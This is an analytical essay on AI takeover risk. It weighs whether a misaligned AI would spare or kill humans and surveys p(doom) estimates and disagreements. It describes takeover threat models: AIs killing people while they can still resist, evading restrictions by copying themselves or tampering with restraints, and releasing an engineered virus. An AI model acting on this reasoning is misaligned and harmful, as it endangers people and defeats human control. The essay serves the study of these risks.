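An AI that cares slightly about humans might also care only about something that resembles us. People who like animals sometimes settle for a plush toy, and an AI that liked humans might prefer an imitation. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans. But he expects it to treat us as we might treat nature if we preserved it while removing all the suffering of wild animals. He expects it to replace us with an improved version, which he counts as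 killing us.

Whether the AI would kill us also depends on how it weighs its concern for us against everything else. Suppose it gains 1,000 points for every star it can use and loses one point for every person it kills. It would lose 8 billion points by killing everyone, as many as it would gain from 8 million stars. If sparing us meant losing one distant galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would kill us, even though it cared about us and the galaxy was a tiny part of what it could reach. But an AI would let us live if it set aside a billionth of its resources for the people it found here, however large those resources grew.

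Critics of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubt that an AI would set resources aside like this. One argues that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Greenblatt answers that humans often do have the kind of concern that would lead them to set resources aside, and that even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The third premise matters here because a true maximiser would behave like the man buying peaches.

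### Trade and reputation

An AI that didn't care about humans might still want something from them. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either amount. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

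This is the law of *comparative advantage*, and it assumes that both countries will continue to exist. It doesn't show that Freedonia gains more from trading with Sylvania than from seizing its land. Horses could still pull carts after cars appeared, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay, and their numbers fell sharply. Many of the horses that remain are alive because people like them. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with us once it can turn our atoms into a better trading partner.

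The possibility of meeting other powerful agents might give an AI a stronger reason to spare us. Turchin, commenting on Yudkowsky's argument, asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out, since they would then be less willing to do business with him. An AI can't quickly be sure that it will never meet another superintelligence, perhaps one built by aliens, and sparing its creators would take few resources and show that it can be trusted. Another commenter replied that a superintelligence would regard humans as a type of rock, and that breaking rocks doesn't damage a reputation for honesty. An alien AI that had killed its own makers might agree. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brains as data and sell them to interested aliens, but few people would consider that being left alone.

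In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), the offer comes from humans. Suppose that in some possible worlds people solve alignment and come to control many star systems. They could run realistic simulations of worlds like ours in which an AI takes over. Whenever a simulated AI left its humans in peace, they would give it ten real planets. An AI that had just taken over our world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If p is the probability that it is, sparing the Earth gains it ten planets with probability p and costs it one with probability 1 − p. Sparing us is the better choice if

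10p > 1 − p, so p > 1/11 ≈ 9%

This would work even on a paperclip maximiser, because it could turn the ten planets into paperclips. But the AI would have to commit itself to sparing us before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real.

Soares's main objection is that there may be too few worlds in which humans succeed. If our success depended on 75 independent coin tosses all coming up heads, only one world in about 4 × 10²² would succeed, and its people wouldn't have enough resources to trade for even a single star for those who had failed. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly that bad. He adds that we could count worlds that split from ours 200 years ago, when much less had been decided. The plan also requires people in the successful worlds to give up planets they could keep for themselves, and the AI to find the argument convincing.

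### While people can still fight back

The arguments about what sparing humans would take assume an AI so secure that humans can't interfere with it. Until it was that secure, it would have fewer resources and face more danger. Christiano thinks this makes indifference a less likely cause of mass death than three others. He considers war between AIs the most likely, because a delay of a few days could lose one AI most of its share, even if it hardly mattered to AIs as a whole. A weak AI might also kill people to carry out a threat, or because it couldn't stop them interfering in any other way. Lastly, an AI might want something other than as many resources as possible, such as turning the Earth itself into a giant data centre.

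This fits Turchin's claim in *AI safety as Grey Goo in disguise* that an AI that grows slowly may be more dangerous than a fast one, because it has to compete with us for a while. A reply to his post argues that fast growth is more dangerous because it leaves less time to find a compromise in which the AI values human cooperation enough to leave us some resources. Slow growth gives humans more to bargain with, but it also gives the AI more reason to fight them. Slow growth would probably help most if people used the time to stop the AI, and do the most harm if they resisted only enough to get in its way.

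Soares thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead, so he doesn't expect a long struggle. Others think several AIs could divide the world between them and leave humans out of the agreement. One commenter notes that European colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered nearly everyone else.

An AI could take over without killing most people. Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill a small share of the population, and that an AI might need human allies for a while. One of his critics answers that coup leaders want living people to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots has no use for subjects. Such an AI might release an engineered virus to simplify the rest of its plan. Barnett has argued that violence takes a lot of resources because people fight hard for their lives. An AI's reasons to avoid a fight are therefore strongest while it is weak, which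 is also when it has the strongest reasons to kill people.

### How many people would die?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He estimates a 25% chance that this leads to human extinction within 300 years, and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject.

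Industrial growth is the largest cause of extinction in his estimate. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone would reward them for it. He first gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough:

85% × 80% = 68%

The AIs might not accept a month's delay, because they are impatient or racing each other. They might also never get round to saving us, just as people neglect many small things they would like to do. Greenblatt then raises the chance of survival to about 75%, because some AIs might care a lot about humans and others might not want to expand quickly.

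| Cause | Large-scale death | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die:

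25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

Greenblatt later raised his estimates in the discussion of the essay. He put the chance that industrial growth would kill most people at about 35%, and the chance that it would cause something like extinction at about 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third. He also counts people as dead if an AI copies their minds into computers against their will, or alters them beyond recognition.

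His figures are not estimates of the fifth premise, because the AIs he considers need not have arbitrary objectives and many of them care about humans to some extent. He agrees with Soares that everyone would die if AIs had all the power and no motive to spare us. They disagree about how often an AI that takes over would lack that motive. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone. They compare survival to a miracle cure that saves someone who has drunk poison but might leave them paralysed from the neck down.

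John Clark Levin, another of Greenblatt's critics, thinks that an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, so the AI would have to either exterminate them or lose. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone or leave a few people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it will kill fewer than 1%. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die.

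Levin's argument is strongest for an AI that people can still hurt. If people could no longer hurt it, their resistance would give it no reason to exterminate them, and it could move them into shelters before ruining the climate. Greenblatt thinks even very slight concern for people might lead the AI to do this, although it might not save the oceans or the rest of nature.

### Survivors in an empty universe

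Soares allows that humanity might survive and get "a small future" in a computer made from an asteroid, in an alien zoo, or even around a star of its own. He hasn't thought much about which of these is most likely, because he cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe. Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Whether AI would kill them needs a separate answer, and a warning of near-certain death should not rest on the claim that humanity would lose the galaxies.

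Those who are more hopeful about survival mostly agree with Soares about the rest of the universe. Greenblatt says humans who survived a takeover would still lose their power, and that the future would probably be much less good. Matolcsi says that on one view he sympathizes with, keeping only the Earth would still be "a huge tragedy".

Christiano's argument works because sparing humanity would take so few of the AI's resources. An AI that used a billionth of its resources to keep us alive would still have the other 99.9999999% for its own goal. If that goal were to make paperclips, humans could live out their lives on a pleasant Earth while the AI filled every galaxy it could reach with them.

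## How likely is it, and what do the estimates measure?

A future in which humans survive but permanently lose control would count as survival in a forecast of human extinction, but as a catastrophe in a forecast of permanent loss of control. Most published estimates combine extinction and loss of control into a single number, and hardly any concern the value of whatever comes after us.

### What the surveys asked

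The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace's project AI Impacts. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 2,778 researchers took part, and 1,321 answered the most general of several questions about extinction. They estimated the probability that advances in AI would, at any time in the future, cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some gave very high figures.

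Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they learned from much of the same human writing, possibly including the results of earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters.

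Other surveys have reached smaller or more specialised groups. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the existential risk field gave estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that compared experts with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
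|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | The same | 10% |
| The audience at a Harvard event, beforehand | Nearly the same | About 50% |
| 59 people at the summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 6% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 1% |

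Much of the variation reflects who answered. People who attend a summit on existential risk, or an evening event about it, have usually decided already that the risk is serious. By contrast, Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. We learn little about whether the argument is good from a low estimate by someone who has never encountered it, or from a high estimate by someone who chose a career because of it.

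People who thought hard about the same question still disagreed widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. That range excludes seven people who answered exactly zero.

Individuals also publish their own estimates, which people in the field call "p(doom)". In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. Nobody can calculate this probability from a record of past AI takeovers, so Hubinger's figure expresses how likely he thinks the outcome is, and its usefulness depends on his reasons. These figures also change easily as people repeat them. For example, Shendruk's article restates Hubinger's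 "within the next decade" as "by 2030".

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Policy opinions like this can't replace estimates of the risk, because someone could hold the same opinion whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

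### Several outcomes in one number

The AI Impacts question groups together at least three of the four outcomes that we need to distinguish to assess this argument. If an AI filled the galaxies with paperclips but left people living comfortably on Earth, those people would count as disempowered. If AIs killed everyone, that would count as extinction whether they then built a joyful civilisation or a worthless one. We can't tell from an answer of 5% how the respondent would divide it between these futures.

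Comments from the summit show that people understood "disempowerment" differently, so they could have agreed about what would happen and still given different estimates. One person put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that this might not make the future "devoid of value". Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even after humans as we know them had gone. A third took the word to mean both that humanity had lost control and that few or none of its values had survived.

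The difference can be large even for one person. In a discussion of the summit's results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt, who gives a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. Together these imply

35% × 25% ≈ 9%

His beliefs imply a 35% chance of loss of control and about a 9% chance of extinction, but neither figure is an estimate of how likely the future is to be empty.

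Writers often treat loss of control, extinction and other catastrophes as interchangeable. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano has also said that he thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not to kill billions of people, so his warning about loss of control is a weaker warning about extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord as putting the risk of human extinction by 2100 at one in six. But Ord's estimate covers any catastrophe that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, which could include a permanent dystopia with billions of people in it.

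Pressman dislikes the term "p(doom)" because people might mean any of seven outcomes by it. The mildest is a world where machines do everything better than we can and we feel useless, and the worst is an AI that tortures people. The others include a slow decline in the human population, replacement by a new intelligent species, and the paperclip maximiser. He points out that someone who stops believing in one outcome can start fearing another instead without changing their estimate.

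Some forecasters have begun to ask narrower questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that in 2026 LEAP's organisers asked for the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. This separates death from loss of power, but it doesn't distinguish the death of a tenth of humanity from extinction. In an earlier round, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the organisers asked about AI's overall impact on human society. That is closer to a question about value, but it gives no estimate of what a world without a human society would be worth.

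The closest thing to an exception is *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of people working on AI risk. It asked how likely the future was to have drastically less value than it could have had, for example because AI systems didn't do what their operators intended. This question covers more than worthless futures, since by MacAskill and Moorhouse's standard even a happy civilisation that never left the solar system could have drastically less value than was possible.

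### Pressman's multiplication

Pressman is one of the few people who have tried to put a number on whether AI successors would be worth anything. He gave a probability to each of six features and multiplied them:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

In order, these are the chances that the successors would be conscious, that there would be more than one of them, that they would care about each other if they wanted to have fun, that they would get bored, that they would avoid wireheading and that they would keep learning. He lowered the result to about one third because a good future might need features he hadn't listed. He also left out his 50% estimate that successors would feel they had free will, which would have halved the product to 23%.

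To estimate the paperclip outcome, which he described as one where nothing of value remains, he multiplied the chances that each feature would be missing:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004

This is 4 in 10 million. Pressman had previously told people the probability was below 1%, and he found the new figure a little extreme himself. He advised readers to take his numbers seriously but not literally.

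His two results leave 54% of the probability unassigned. Six features that can each be present or missing make 64 combinations. The first product covers only the combination with all six present, and the second covers only the one with all six missing.

One reader pointed out that the fragility of value would make all 62 of these futures worthless, or nearly so, because each has lost something essential. Anyone who accepts it should therefore subtract the first product from 1:

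1 − 0.46 = 0.54

The reader who worked this out doesn't accept the premise, and thinks that trillions of identical beings in perfect bliss would be better than nothing. For someone who does accept it, Pressman's figures imply that a worthless future is slightly more likely than a good one. His reduction to one third, which he meant as a modest correction, would raise the chance of a worthless future to two thirds.

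There are also positions in between. Treating the features as independent, as Pressman did, the same six figures give these results:

| A future is worthless if it lacks | Probability |
|---|---|
| All six features | 0.00004% |
| At least three | 2% |
| At least two | 15% |
| Any one | 54% |

Changing the inputs matters much less than choosing between "all six" and "any one", which changes Pressman's original answer by a factor of more than a million. If each feature is twice as likely to be missing as he thought, the chance that all six are missing rises from 0.00004% to about 0.003%, and the chance that at least one is missing rises from 54% to 82%. More research into whether AIs get bored would improve one of the inputs, but it couldn't show whether a future without boredom would be worthless.

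The features also don't have to count equally. Someone who thinks that only consciousness is essential, and the rest merely desirable, would put the chance of a worthless future at 20%, Pressman's estimate of the chance that the successors aren't conscious. Another reader suggested that a future's value depends on whichever essential feature it has least of. On that view, a universe of conscious, curious and varied beings who were always miserable would have no value to offset their misery.

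Readers also objected that the features are not independent. The clearest case is caring about others. Pressman's 99% chance that the successors would care about others assumed that they wanted to have fun, so he couldn't use the remaining 1% for a world in which they didn't. If there were no other minds, caring about them would be impossible, and the chance that this feature was missing would be 100%. This correction alone makes the paperclip figure a hundred times higher, though still only 4 in 100,000.

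The other features may also go missing together, since an AI that relied on search much more than Pressman expects might lack nearly all of them. If the failures overlapped as much as his estimates for the individual features allow, the chance that all six were missing would be 10%, and the chance that at least one was missing would fall to about 21%. The two readings would then be closer, but they would still differ by a factor of about two.

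Another objection is that none of this measures the probability of a paperclip maximiser. As one reader wrote, a self-aware, cooperative paperclip maximiser that keeps learning and doesn't get stuck in loops is still a paperclip maximiser. Pressman estimated the chance that successors would lack every feature on his list. An AI could have most of those features and still have an arbitrary objective, like Barnett's happy paperclip makers. Whether a future of such AIs would be empty depends on how much their happiness counts.

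### How the five premises combine

The same difficulties arise with the five premises behind the paperclip scenario. If they are independent, the 80% chances that make the whole argument 33% likely need only drop to 50% each to make it 3% likely:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

It would be easy to conclude from this that anyone who is unsure about every step should dismiss the scenario. But that holds only if learning that one premise was true would leave the others exactly as likely as before. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AIs will be the single-minded agents that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. If they are, each premise has a 95% chance of being true, and if they aren't, each has a 5% chance. Every premise taken alone still has a probability of 50%, but the chance that all five are true is

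0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.39

This is more than twelve times the earlier result, even though the person is just as unsure about each premise. Five premises at 80% each can have a joint probability anywhere from zero to 80%. It is zero if exactly one premise is false in each possible future, and 80% if the premises are either all true or all false.

The premises of this argument do support each other. Human extinction and an empty future both become much more likely once we assume a true maximiser with a goal unrelated to human values. Suppose that the premises predicting them each have a 95% chance of being true, given the ones before, and that highly intelligent agents can indeed have arbitrary goals. Most of the doubt then concerns whether training would produce such a goal and whether the AI would pursue it without limit:

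| Chance of each of these two premises | Chance of the whole argument |
|---|---|
| 80% | 58% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 20% | 4% |

As before, these results assume that AI has already overtaken humanity, and the chance of unlimited pursuit also assumes that the AI's goal is arbitrary. The 95% estimate for an empty future would be too high if the goal were only slightly mistaken.

### Could a simple model reveal the danger?

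Better evidence about the premises would help more than better arithmetic. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson explain in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) why this evidence may be hard to get. A direct test of whether a very powerful AI would kill everyone is too dangerous to run, and even indirect tests may require building more powerful AIs. The alternative is to study the question in theory, using a simplified model of the world.

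The paper gives the example of a rocket that Alice aims straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model could get many details wrong and still help to settle this dispute, but a model in which the Moon stands still would be useless because it leaves out the motion that Bob's argument depends on.

The claim that interests Kovarik and colleagues is that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true. They set out a typical argument for it, and work out what a model would need in order to test each step:

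- The things people care about must not be basic parts of the model. If an AI has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", the model has assumed away the difficulty of defining harm.
- The AI must be able to take apart nearly anything for its resources.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way around its restrictions. It might act through other agents, copy itself, tamper with whatever restrains it, or do something its designers hadn't foreseen.

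The model's designers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. Finally, for a rigorous proof, excellent researchers must be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. The real world meets every condition except this last one. Meeting each of the other conditions makes a model more complicated and so harder to solve, which is why Kovarik and colleagues suggest that extinction by AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

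The mathematical models of imperfect goals do badly by these standards. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of online posts, the community's wellbeing is a number, and nobody can die. In Cross and colleagues' railway junction, the AI can crash the trains but can't melt them down for steel. These models show how a mistaken goal can lead to a bad result, but not whether a real AI with such a goal would kill people.

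Simpler work can still be useful. Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might divide the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. The experiments on reward-seeking do something similar, since they test how training affects an AI's motives but not what a superintelligence would do with them. Researchers could also run good experiments on a model that is too complicated to solve. But if Kovarik and colleagues are right about the difficulty, we can infer very little from the lack of a convincing formal demonstration, because we would expect to lack one in a safe world as well as in a dangerous one.

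Testing the claim about an empty future would be even harder, because the model would also have to represent what makes an AI's life worth something, and its builders would first have to agree on that.

### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined where opposing arguments about AI differ. They used several language models to analyze opinions that guests gave on Lex Fridman's interview podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each opinion into a chain of premises and sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about cause and effect, and values.

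The researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82% of the remaining pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other. The researchers then looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the two speakers settled every other disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
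|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the dangers are manageable, while Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible in the long run. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy answers that those technologies gave people a chance to recover from mistakes.

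The guests' stated reasons may not be their real ones. About three quarters of the conclusions also relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, so the language models had to infer it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196, which supports the method but doesn't show whether the guests were candid.

If the main disagreements are about causes and forecasts, evidence could gradually reduce them. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both learn from how quickly AI improves and how often its failures turn out to be reversible. But the guests mostly discussed whether AI would escape human control, which they could do without deciding what an AI's life would be worth.

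Disagreements about an empty future may look more like another debate in the study, about AI companions. In that debate, 33.4% of disagreements were about values, although the sample was so small that the high figure could be due to chance. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes companion chatbots, said they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from a machine could count as the human connection people were missing. Yudkowsky and a hedonist could likewise agree on every fact about a civilisation without boredom and still disagree about what it was worth.
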